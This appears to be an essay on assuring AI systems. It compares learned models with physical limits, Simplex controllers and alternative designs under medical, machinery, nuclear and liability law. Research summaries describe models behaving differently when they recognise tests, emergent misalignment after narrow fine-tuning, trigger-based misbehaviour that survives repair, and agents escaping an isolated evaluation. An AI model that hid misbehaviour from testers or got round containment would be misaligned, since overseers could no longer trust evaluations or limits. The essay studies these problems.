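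An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never fails when it classifies an input as a test, and fails 1% of the time otherwise. It classifies 999 of every 1,000 trials as tests, but only half of its real uses. In 30,000 trials, the developers should expect 0.3 failures, so they have about a 74% chance of seeing none. In real use, the model fails 0.5% of the time, or 5,000 times a day at a million uses. More trials would not fix the estimate, because they would only measure the model's behaviour in tests more precisely.

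Developers can make tests more realistic or check behaviour in real use, and both should help. But as a model gets better at recognising tests, developers will need more realistic ones, and they cannot easily prove that the model did not recognise a test.

### When a small change alters everything

Developers and customers often adjust a finished model by fine-tuning it on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can change the model's behaviour outside that task, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

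*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was clearest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on flawed code that the user had requested for a security course, and the broad change largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the text in the two experiments was nearly identical and only the apparent intention differed. A developer who inspected only the code would have struggled to predict which dataset was dangerous.

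*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same effect after fine-tuning on several artificial datasets, after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training. In the 2026 experiments on the persona subspace, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse.

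These results undermine the assumption that safety tests of a model still apply after someone adjusts it, because a narrow adjustment can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. They do not show that ordinary fine-tuning usually makes a model malicious. The researchers chose harmful data on purpose, and the reported rates depend strongly on which questions they asked afterwards.

#### A hazard that was already there

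In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside four open-weight models. They found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's role as an assistant. They also produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models by adjusting single features directly.

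The researchers traced the features to web documents of the kind used in models' main training, including many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

If a small adjustment can bring out a harmful character, the well-behaved model probably already contained much of what it needed to produce one. Its safety training would then resemble a good valve on a chlorine tank, which may work for years but leaves the chlorine on site.

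#### Repairs that may only hide the problem

Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model to good behaviour by fine-tuning it on just a few hundred harmless examples. This suggests that bad behaviour may be easy to correct even when it is easy to cause.

Other evidence suggests caution in measuring a correction. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who studied models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain words or a certain context. The researchers tried several remedies, including mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original harmful training data. A regulator therefore could not accept a clean result on general questions as proof that the problem had gone, although this does not show that Wang and colleagues' repair was superficial.

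### The limit has to hold as well

If nobody can show that a model is safe, engineers can surround it with a system they trust more. *GURU* describes a long-standing pattern for this, the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller runs a system until the system nears the edge of its safe range, then a decision module hands control to a simple, verified controller. Engineers have applied the idea to aircraft and spacecraft.

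Simplex is an active safeguard, so it has to act in time. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres and can climb at 5 metres per second. If the handover takes up to 2 seconds and the drone needs another 4 metres to stop climbing, the module has to act by 106 metres. Engineers can check this calculation without understanding the learned controller. They also have to check the altimeter, because a 15-metre error would exceed the 14-metre margin.

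Software that confines an AI system needs the same scrutiny. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the following month. Isolation is an external limit only if it works, so someone has to verify it before relying on it.

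### The seven conditions applied to AI

The table below uses the seven conditions for relying on an inherent feature in a reactor to compare a model with an external limit. The middle column covers a large learned model on its own. The right-hand column covers the slow robot arm from the earlier example, which the same model controls but whose motor and gears limit its speed.

| Condition | Learned model alone | Arm with a physical speed limit |
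|---|---|---|
| The developer names the hazard | Possible for one harm, such as a wrong dose, but difficult for a general assistant | Yes: injury from being struck |
| Quantity or physics caps the worst case | No: a low failure rate is not a cap | Yes: about 0.06 joules |
| The mechanism needs no signal, outside power or person | Unclear: the model can refuse without help, but new wording may change its answer | Yes, unless a program enforces the speed |
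| Engineers have tested it under the failure in question | Partly: they can try hostile inputs, but not all of them, and the model may recognise a test | Yes, once they have commanded full speed and measured it |
| The evidence has stated limits, and later changes stay inside them | Rarely: few developers can define the inputs covered, and fine-tuning can take the model outside them | Yes, for a stated mass, speed and tool |
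| The developer counts new and transferred hazards | Partly: a cautious model may refuse urgent, legitimate requests | Only after checking for crushing and cutting |
| The remaining gain is smaller than the cheapest improvement | Cannot be shown without a cap on the cost of a failure | Probably, for injury from being struck |

The model's most serious failure is on the second condition, because the others depend on having a definite limit to test and maintain. Filtering the training data comes closer to meeting this condition, but a user can supply the missing information, so filtering does not set a definite limit on the harm either.

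Under the last condition, a model that fails on its own can pass if something outside it limits the harm. Suppose a shop's refund assistant handles a million requests a day and has passed 30,000 clean trials. It could still make up to 36,500 mistakes a year. If the payment system refuses any refund above $100, those mistakes could cost up to $3.65 million a year, and a $500,000 improvement that prevented them would pay for itself in about 50 days. After 3 billion clean trials, the expected loss would be at most $36.50 a year, and hardly any improvement would be worth buying.

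Without the $100 limit, a single mistake might cost any amount, and even 3 billion trials would not settle the question. Testing can therefore be enough for a learned component if something else limits the loss from each failure and the tests resemble real use. But the refund limit is itself software, so the shop would have to verify it.

### Physical models are also approximations

Defenders of learned systems can answer that engineers use simplified models of a reactor rather than applying the laws of physics to it directly. Those models, and the measurements fed into them, can be wrong. In the German AVR reactor, for example, the fuel ran far hotter than the operators had calculated.

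This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats physics as a guarantee of safety. A passive cooling system with many interacting parts may resemble a learned model, and both need testing.

But an engineer can limit the damage from a wrong physical model. One way is to add a margin. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers in other fields can treat everything they are unsure about as extra stress and build for it, but that this rarely works for software. Another way is to rely on a quantity that does not depend on the details. A small stock of fission products stays small even if the reactor's designers have badly misjudged the flow of helium. Nobody has found a similar quantity in a large language model that limits the harm its words can do.

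Experience can also make up for missing theory. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which ran on complex software and reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. A model that performed well for years in thousands of hospitals would deserve considerable trust. But that evidence comes only after the model has been approved, and developers tend to replace a model long before it has such a record.

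### Could interpretability fill the gap?

The case against learned behaviour rests partly on ignorance of how models work, which researchers are reducing. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into recognisable features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that could predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. Inspectors might one day monitor such features as engineers monitor pressure.

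Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. The 2026 work on the persona subspace identified a small part of this activity that four unrelated subjects had in common. Fine-tuning normally raised the rate of broad misalignment to 27.7%, but the rate was 0.0% when the researchers blocked this shared activity throughout fine-tuning. When they added it to a model that had never been fine-tuned, misalignment rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%. This is much closer to a physical mechanism than a list of test results is, because the researchers changed a cause and the effect followed.

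It still falls short of a law. Applying the same intervention to the parameter updates had almost no effect, leaving misalignment at 26.6%. Editing the parameters after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency either. The 0.0% was also measured on a particular set of questions, so it has the same limits as any other test result. Finding one route to bad behaviour does not show that there are no others. Researchers would need to explain most of what a model does, and show that the explanation holds for new inputs, before they could use that explanation as engineers use the expansion of metal.

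Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) set a standard of this kind in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that when people need very high confidence, testing alone is insufficient and engineers must thoroughly understand how critical components work inside. The 2024 version of the report asked for "near-complete understanding" and noted that, from this perspective, such understanding is infeasible for machine learning. Interpretability is the most direct way to disprove that judgement, but the results so far explain particular tendencies rather than whole models.

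### Could proof fill it?

A mathematical proof would avoid the limits of sampling, since it covers every case that its assumptions allow. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that the proof may contain a mistake, though better tools can make this less likely. They add that it applies only to a description of the world, which may be wrong, as with the wet warehouse floor. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but they could not name one that qualified. In 2011 they reported that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

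Learning makes the second problem harder. A self-driving car, for example, usually gets its picture of its surroundings from a trained vision system, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that, from a dependability perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of such a picture.

A proof can still be very useful for the parts of a system that are not learned, such as the Simplex module that takes over near a boundary. If an ordinary sensor measures the boundary, the proof does not have to depend on a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend this approach in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They observe that attention tends to move from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as AI takes over more of a system, and they argue that the focus should move back to safe use.

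## How to compare alternative designs for an AI system in medicine, machinery and nuclear plants

Engineers have more designs to compare when they judge the whole system, not only the model. A hospital that doubts a learned model's drug doses could train a better model. It could also go back to a fixed dosing table, or keep the model and buy a pump with a lower maximum flow rate.

### What counts as an alternative

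Developers who already have a learned model tend to consider another learned model first as an alternative. The table lists six kinds of alternative, using a hospital dosing system as the example.

| Alternative | In the hospital | What someone has to test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A nurse sets the dose | Little, if the hospital has recorded past errors |
| Fixed rules | A program looks up the dose in a table | Every entry in the table, and the program |
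| A simpler or narrower model | A model with three inputs, for one drug | The whole model, but in fewer situations |
| Different training data | The same kind of model, trained on more hospitals' records | The whole model again |
| Fewer permissions | The model suggests a dose and a nurse sets it | How nurses respond to the suggestions |
| An external limit | A pump that cannot exceed a set rate | The pump, for the hazard it limits |

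The first two rows are easy to forget. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, points out that engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology, so AI may not be the right choice.

An alternative that involves retraining the model needs extensive testing because the old test results provide little evidence about the retrained model. Reducing the model's permissions or adding an external limit leaves the model itself unchanged, so engineers can keep most of their evidence and test only the change.

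*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a UK Office for Nuclear Regulation report on trial projects with nuclear companies, describes a model that Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are considering for checking X-ray images of welds. The model would have to be shown, with 95% confidence, to detect at least 90% of the defects that need action. A test on 29 such defects would be enough if the model found them all, because a model that detected exactly 90% would do so only about 4.7% of the time.

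Even 29 defects can be hard to collect, because good welders produce few. Suppose the developers train five versions on different data and test them all on the same 29 defects. If each version detects 90% of defects and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 21% chance that at least one detects all 29 by luck. The developers would therefore need to test the best version again on new defects.

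The Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests first assessing the impact of each change, since not every change requires a complete new validation. It also found that a model trained for a single task is easier to check than generative AI with many uses.

Training one of the largest models costs so much that developers cannot train several full versions to compare them. They can train smaller ones, as researchers did to study filtered training data, but the results may not hold at full size.

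It therefore makes sense to try the cheap alternatives first. If the harm that remains after adding a physical limit is smaller than the cost of preventing it by retraining, nobody needs to retrain. But a team might stop there even though the cheap alternatives do nothing about a serious hazard.

### An invented example: setting an infusion rate

All the facts and numbers in this example are invented. A group of hospitals gives 10,000 patients a year a drug that raises blood pressure, each for one day. Most need between 2 and 12 millilitres an hour. Rates up to 20 do no lasting harm to any adult, but higher rates can cause a stroke. The hospitals consider three designs:

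- **Fixed table.** A nurse enters the patient's weight and blood pressure every hour, and a program looks up the rate. The highest rate in the table is 15 millilitres an hour.
- **Learned model alone.** The model reads the monitors and sets a new rate every five minutes. The pump can deliver up to 200 millilitres an hour.
- **Learned model with a limited pump.** The same model controls a pump whose motor and gears cannot exceed 15 millilitres an hour.

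| Each year | Fixed table | Learned model alone | Learned model, limited pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious overdoses | None while the program works | Unknown, perhaps as many as 288 | None at the standard drug strength |
| Serious underdoses | 300 | 120 | 130 |
| Missed deteriorations | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Running cost | $100,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 |

#### Overdose

The model makes 288 decisions for each patient, or 2.88 million a year across all patients. After 30,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which would mean 288 overdoses a year, though the true number could also be zero.

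With the limited pump, nobody needs to know how often the model errs. The limit costs $50,000 and causes ten more underdoses a year. If an underdose costs $5,000 and a serious overdose $500,000, the limit pays for itself by preventing one serious overdose every five years. A developer who wanted to omit the limit because of its cost would have to show that the model errs less than once in 14.4 million decisions, which would take about 43 million trials without an error.

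The pump limits the volume of fluid, not the amount of drug. If a pharmacist supplied the drug at double strength, 15 millilitres an hour would deliver as much of it as 30 at the usual strength. The hospitals would have to stock only one strength or choose a lower limit. For many real drugs, a rate that is safe for one patient could kill another, so no single maximum would work.

The limit is also no reason to prefer the learned model, because the same pump would work with the fixed table. The limit settles only whether to use an unrestricted pump.

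#### Underdose and missed deterioration

The model causes fewer underdoses than the table because it responds within minutes. The limited pump makes underdoses slightly worse, which is a small hazard transfer. Forty patients a year need more than its limit of 15 millilitres an hour, and staff connect a second pump in time for only 30 of them.

The pump's maximum rate does little to prevent missed deterioration. When a patient starts to bleed internally, blood pressure falls. The model raises the drug rate, so the pressure looks normal and nobody notices the bleeding. Most of these patients need only a modest increase, so the pump never reaches its maximum. A nurse who enters the readings by hand is more likely to see that something is wrong.

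Suppose a missed deterioration costs $50,000. Excluding overdoses, harm and running costs then total $2.1 million a year for the table and $2.6 million for the model with the limited pump. The model would be cheaper only if a missed deterioration cost less than $25,000.

An engineer then proposes an alarm that sounds whenever the model has raised the rate by half within an hour. It costs $20,000 a year, including the time staff spend on false alarms, and reduces missed deteriorations from 30 to 12. The model's total falls to $1.72 million, which is now less than the table's because of a cheap feature that was not in any of the original three designs. Nobody relying on the pump's maximum would have had a reason to look for that feature.

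### Medical devices

Rules for dangerous products usually set the order in which a manufacturer should try different kinds of protection. This is weaker than a duty to compare designs, because a company can follow the order within a design it should not have chosen.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, sets out such an order. Its 2019 edition requires the manufacturer to consider three kinds of measure, in this priority:

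1. inherently safe design and manufacture
2. protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process
3. safety information and, where appropriate, training.

The manufacturer must also check whether a measure creates new hazards, which would reveal the limited pump's extra underdoses. The standard therefore requires some analysis of options for each risk, but it does not require a company with a learned model to consider whether a dosing table would be better overall.

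In June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. The guidance does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI. ISO explained in the final draft that the guidance does not create a new risk management process or expand the standard's requirements, so it does not add a duty to compare alternative designs.

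The draft does recommend that a manufacturer decide at the start what performance is acceptable. This would make any comparison more honest, because test results could otherwise influence the standard the manufacturer sets. In the infusion example, the hospitals would decide how many missed deteriorations they could accept before learning that the model missed 30.

European medical device law comes closer to requiring a comparison of designs in one respect. A manufacturer's clinical evaluation must consider the alternative treatments currently available. But these are other ways of treating the patient, and may not include other ways of building the device.

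### Machinery

ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery, has a similar order: inherently safe design, then guards and other protective measures, then information for users. Its 2010 edition allows a designer to compare a machine's risks with those of similar machinery if their designs, uses and hazards are comparable. This comparison is optional and does not replace the machine's own risk assessment.

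The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which generally applies from 20 January 2027, makes the order law. It also requires an independent body to assess systems with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning if they perform a safety function. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves.

The control system must meet three further requirements:

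- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which have to be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety.

The first requirement is close to an external limit, though a manufacturer could meet it with software instead of a physical stop. None of the three requires a comparison with a machine that does not learn.

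"Self-evolving" clearly describes a system that keeps learning after it is sold. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that stopped learning in the factory, though such a model can be just as hard to check.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

Article 9 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must first use design and development to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify, as far as technically feasible. They must then control the remaining risks, and finally give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training.

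Article 9's phrase "technically feasible" implies a limited comparison, because a provider cannot know what is feasible without considering other designs. But the article does not require providers to document a search for alternatives to the whole system. The Act's rules on technical documentation help a little, since they require providers to explain their main design choices and trade-offs, but a provider could explain why it chose one model over another without mentioning a design that had no model.

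These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The new dates depend on the type of system:

- Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027.
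- Systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of them, must comply from 2 August 2028. This group can include medical devices.
- Machinery has moved to a separate track. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system that only improves performance or convenience no longer counts as one, even inside a regulated machine. The narrower definition could exclude systems that affect safety indirectly.

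The transition rules let a manufacturer keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the deadline, as long as its design does not change significantly. A significant change triggers the full requirements, so a company with an old, mediocre model may hesitate to replace it with a safer one.

### Nuclear plants

The 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators states that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, but it is useful on how to compare designs. The regulators classify a system by how much it does without people and how serious its failure would be. People have time to check the output of a tool that helps design a safety system, but they may not have time to check the output of a model that controls a reactor. The plant therefore needs something more robust to contain that model's mistakes.

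The regulators knew of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. The cost test for reactor improvements depends on an accident frequency, so nobody can apply it to a learned component in the usual way. But the regulators note that if other components limit what the AI can output, as the pump does, it may be possible to eliminate the consequences of an unexpected failure.

The paper also has a good example of hazard transfer. A model analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems. An engineer who examined only the turbine could miss the effect on the reactor.

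The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clearer guidance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the guides on safety-related software were adequate for AI but might need supplementing. In September 2025, Dennis presented staff recommendations for developing the clearer guidance in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025). None of this adds a specific duty to compare AI with other technology.

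Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation goes further in its April 2026 report, writing that risk assessments should compare AI systems with alternatives over the system's lifetime and include the benefits. This follows from the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Office states that the report is not a formal regulatory position and acknowledges that there is often little real-world data for such a comparison.

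One of its trial projects shows that the comparison can be awkward. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services are considering a model that would pick out certain items from mixed radioactive waste. People now do this through careful visual inspection and radiation checks, and they put no items in the wrong category. The model detects about 80% of the items it should.

Visual inspection already has an error rate of zero, so an automated system can't be more accurate. But the companies want to sort waste faster, and the work can expose people to radiation. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns the sites, estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million if it worked across many kinds of waste. The companies therefore aim to replace visual inspection while keeping the error rate at zero.

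A separate radiation detector would check the items that the model picks out. If it checks only those, it can correct the model's false alarms but will not find the fifth of the items that the model overlooks. An alternative is to scan everything, which might be slower but would not depend on the model. The Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests starting with stricter controls and relaxing them as operators gather evidence, and this approach would help in choosing between the two designs.

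### Reasonable alternative designs in US product liability

In the United States, a court may compare designs after someone has been hurt. Courts usually start with the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, but they do not have to follow it.

Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person normally has to show that such an alternative was available. The court can consider the alternative's cost and its effect on how well the product works. An alternative that would have prevented the injury is not enough if it would also have introduced other dangers that were just as great.

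There are several exceptions:

- The injured person may not need an alternative if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, such as a new pump that suddenly empties itself.
- Some courts may find a design manifestly unreasonable because it is very dangerous and has little use.
- A product that breaks a relevant safety law can be defective without any comparison.
- For prescription drugs and medical devices, the Restatement asks whether reasonable doctors would prescribe the product to any group of patients. This is much harder for an injured patient to win on, and few courts have adopted it.

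States also differ in what an injured person must prove. A Texas statute requires proof of a safer alternative. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015 and asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, an injured person can rely on consumers' expectations or make the manufacturer justify its design.

#### Recent AI cases and bills

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver was using Autopilot. Tesla's share of the award was about $243 million, mostly punitive damages. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Of the six alternatives, that design corresponds to the same model with fewer permissions.

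In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered an alternative design.

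In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT could have ended conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility.

The two Florida cases did not require proof of an alternative design, but the lawyers still had reason to offer one. A jury can more easily call a design unsafe if it can picture a safer one. Most of the alternatives in these cases are restrictions placed around a model, and few involve training it differently.

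The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. As introduced, it adopts the reasonable alternative design test, with an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that a different design would not have helped.

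### Proving what another model would have done

A developer can object that nobody knows what output a differently trained model would have produced. Retraining could cost millions, and the new model might make different mistakes. Even the same model can give different answers to the same question.

The simplest reply is to choose an alternative that does not need retraining. If the records show that a model ordered 180 millilitres an hour, an expert can say with confidence what a pump limited to 15 would have delivered. An expert can also run the recorded readings through a fixed dosing table to find the dose it would have given.

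When the alternative is a retrained model, an expert can give both models the same input many times. Suppose the original gives dangerous advice in 400 of 1,000 runs and the retrained model does so in 20. Even if all 20 of those failures fell among the 400 cases where the original failed, the retrained model would have avoided the harmful answer in the other 380. The chance that it would have avoided the harm is therefore at least 95%, well above the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require.

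The argument is weaker if the retrained model fails 300 times. The minimum chance is then only 25%, but the actual chance is 70% if the two models' failures are unrelated. The outcome of a lawsuit could depend on whether the court assumes the failures are unrelated, and there may be no way to test that assumption.

Replaying a long conversation is harder still. Once the retrained model gives a different answer, the person might have replied differently, so the rest of the record no longer applies. An expert can compare the models at the first dangerous answer but can only guess what would have followed.

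The Restatement weakens the objection. An injured person does not have to build a prototype, and a qualified expert's testimony can be enough if it reasonably supports the claim that the alternative was practical when the product was sold. A court is therefore unlikely to require a fully trained alternative model. But an expert still needs evidence, and the developer usually holds most of it, including earlier versions of the model and records of what it did. A developer that compared alternatives before release and kept the results would be better able to answer the claim, unless the results showed that it had rejected a safer design without a good reason.
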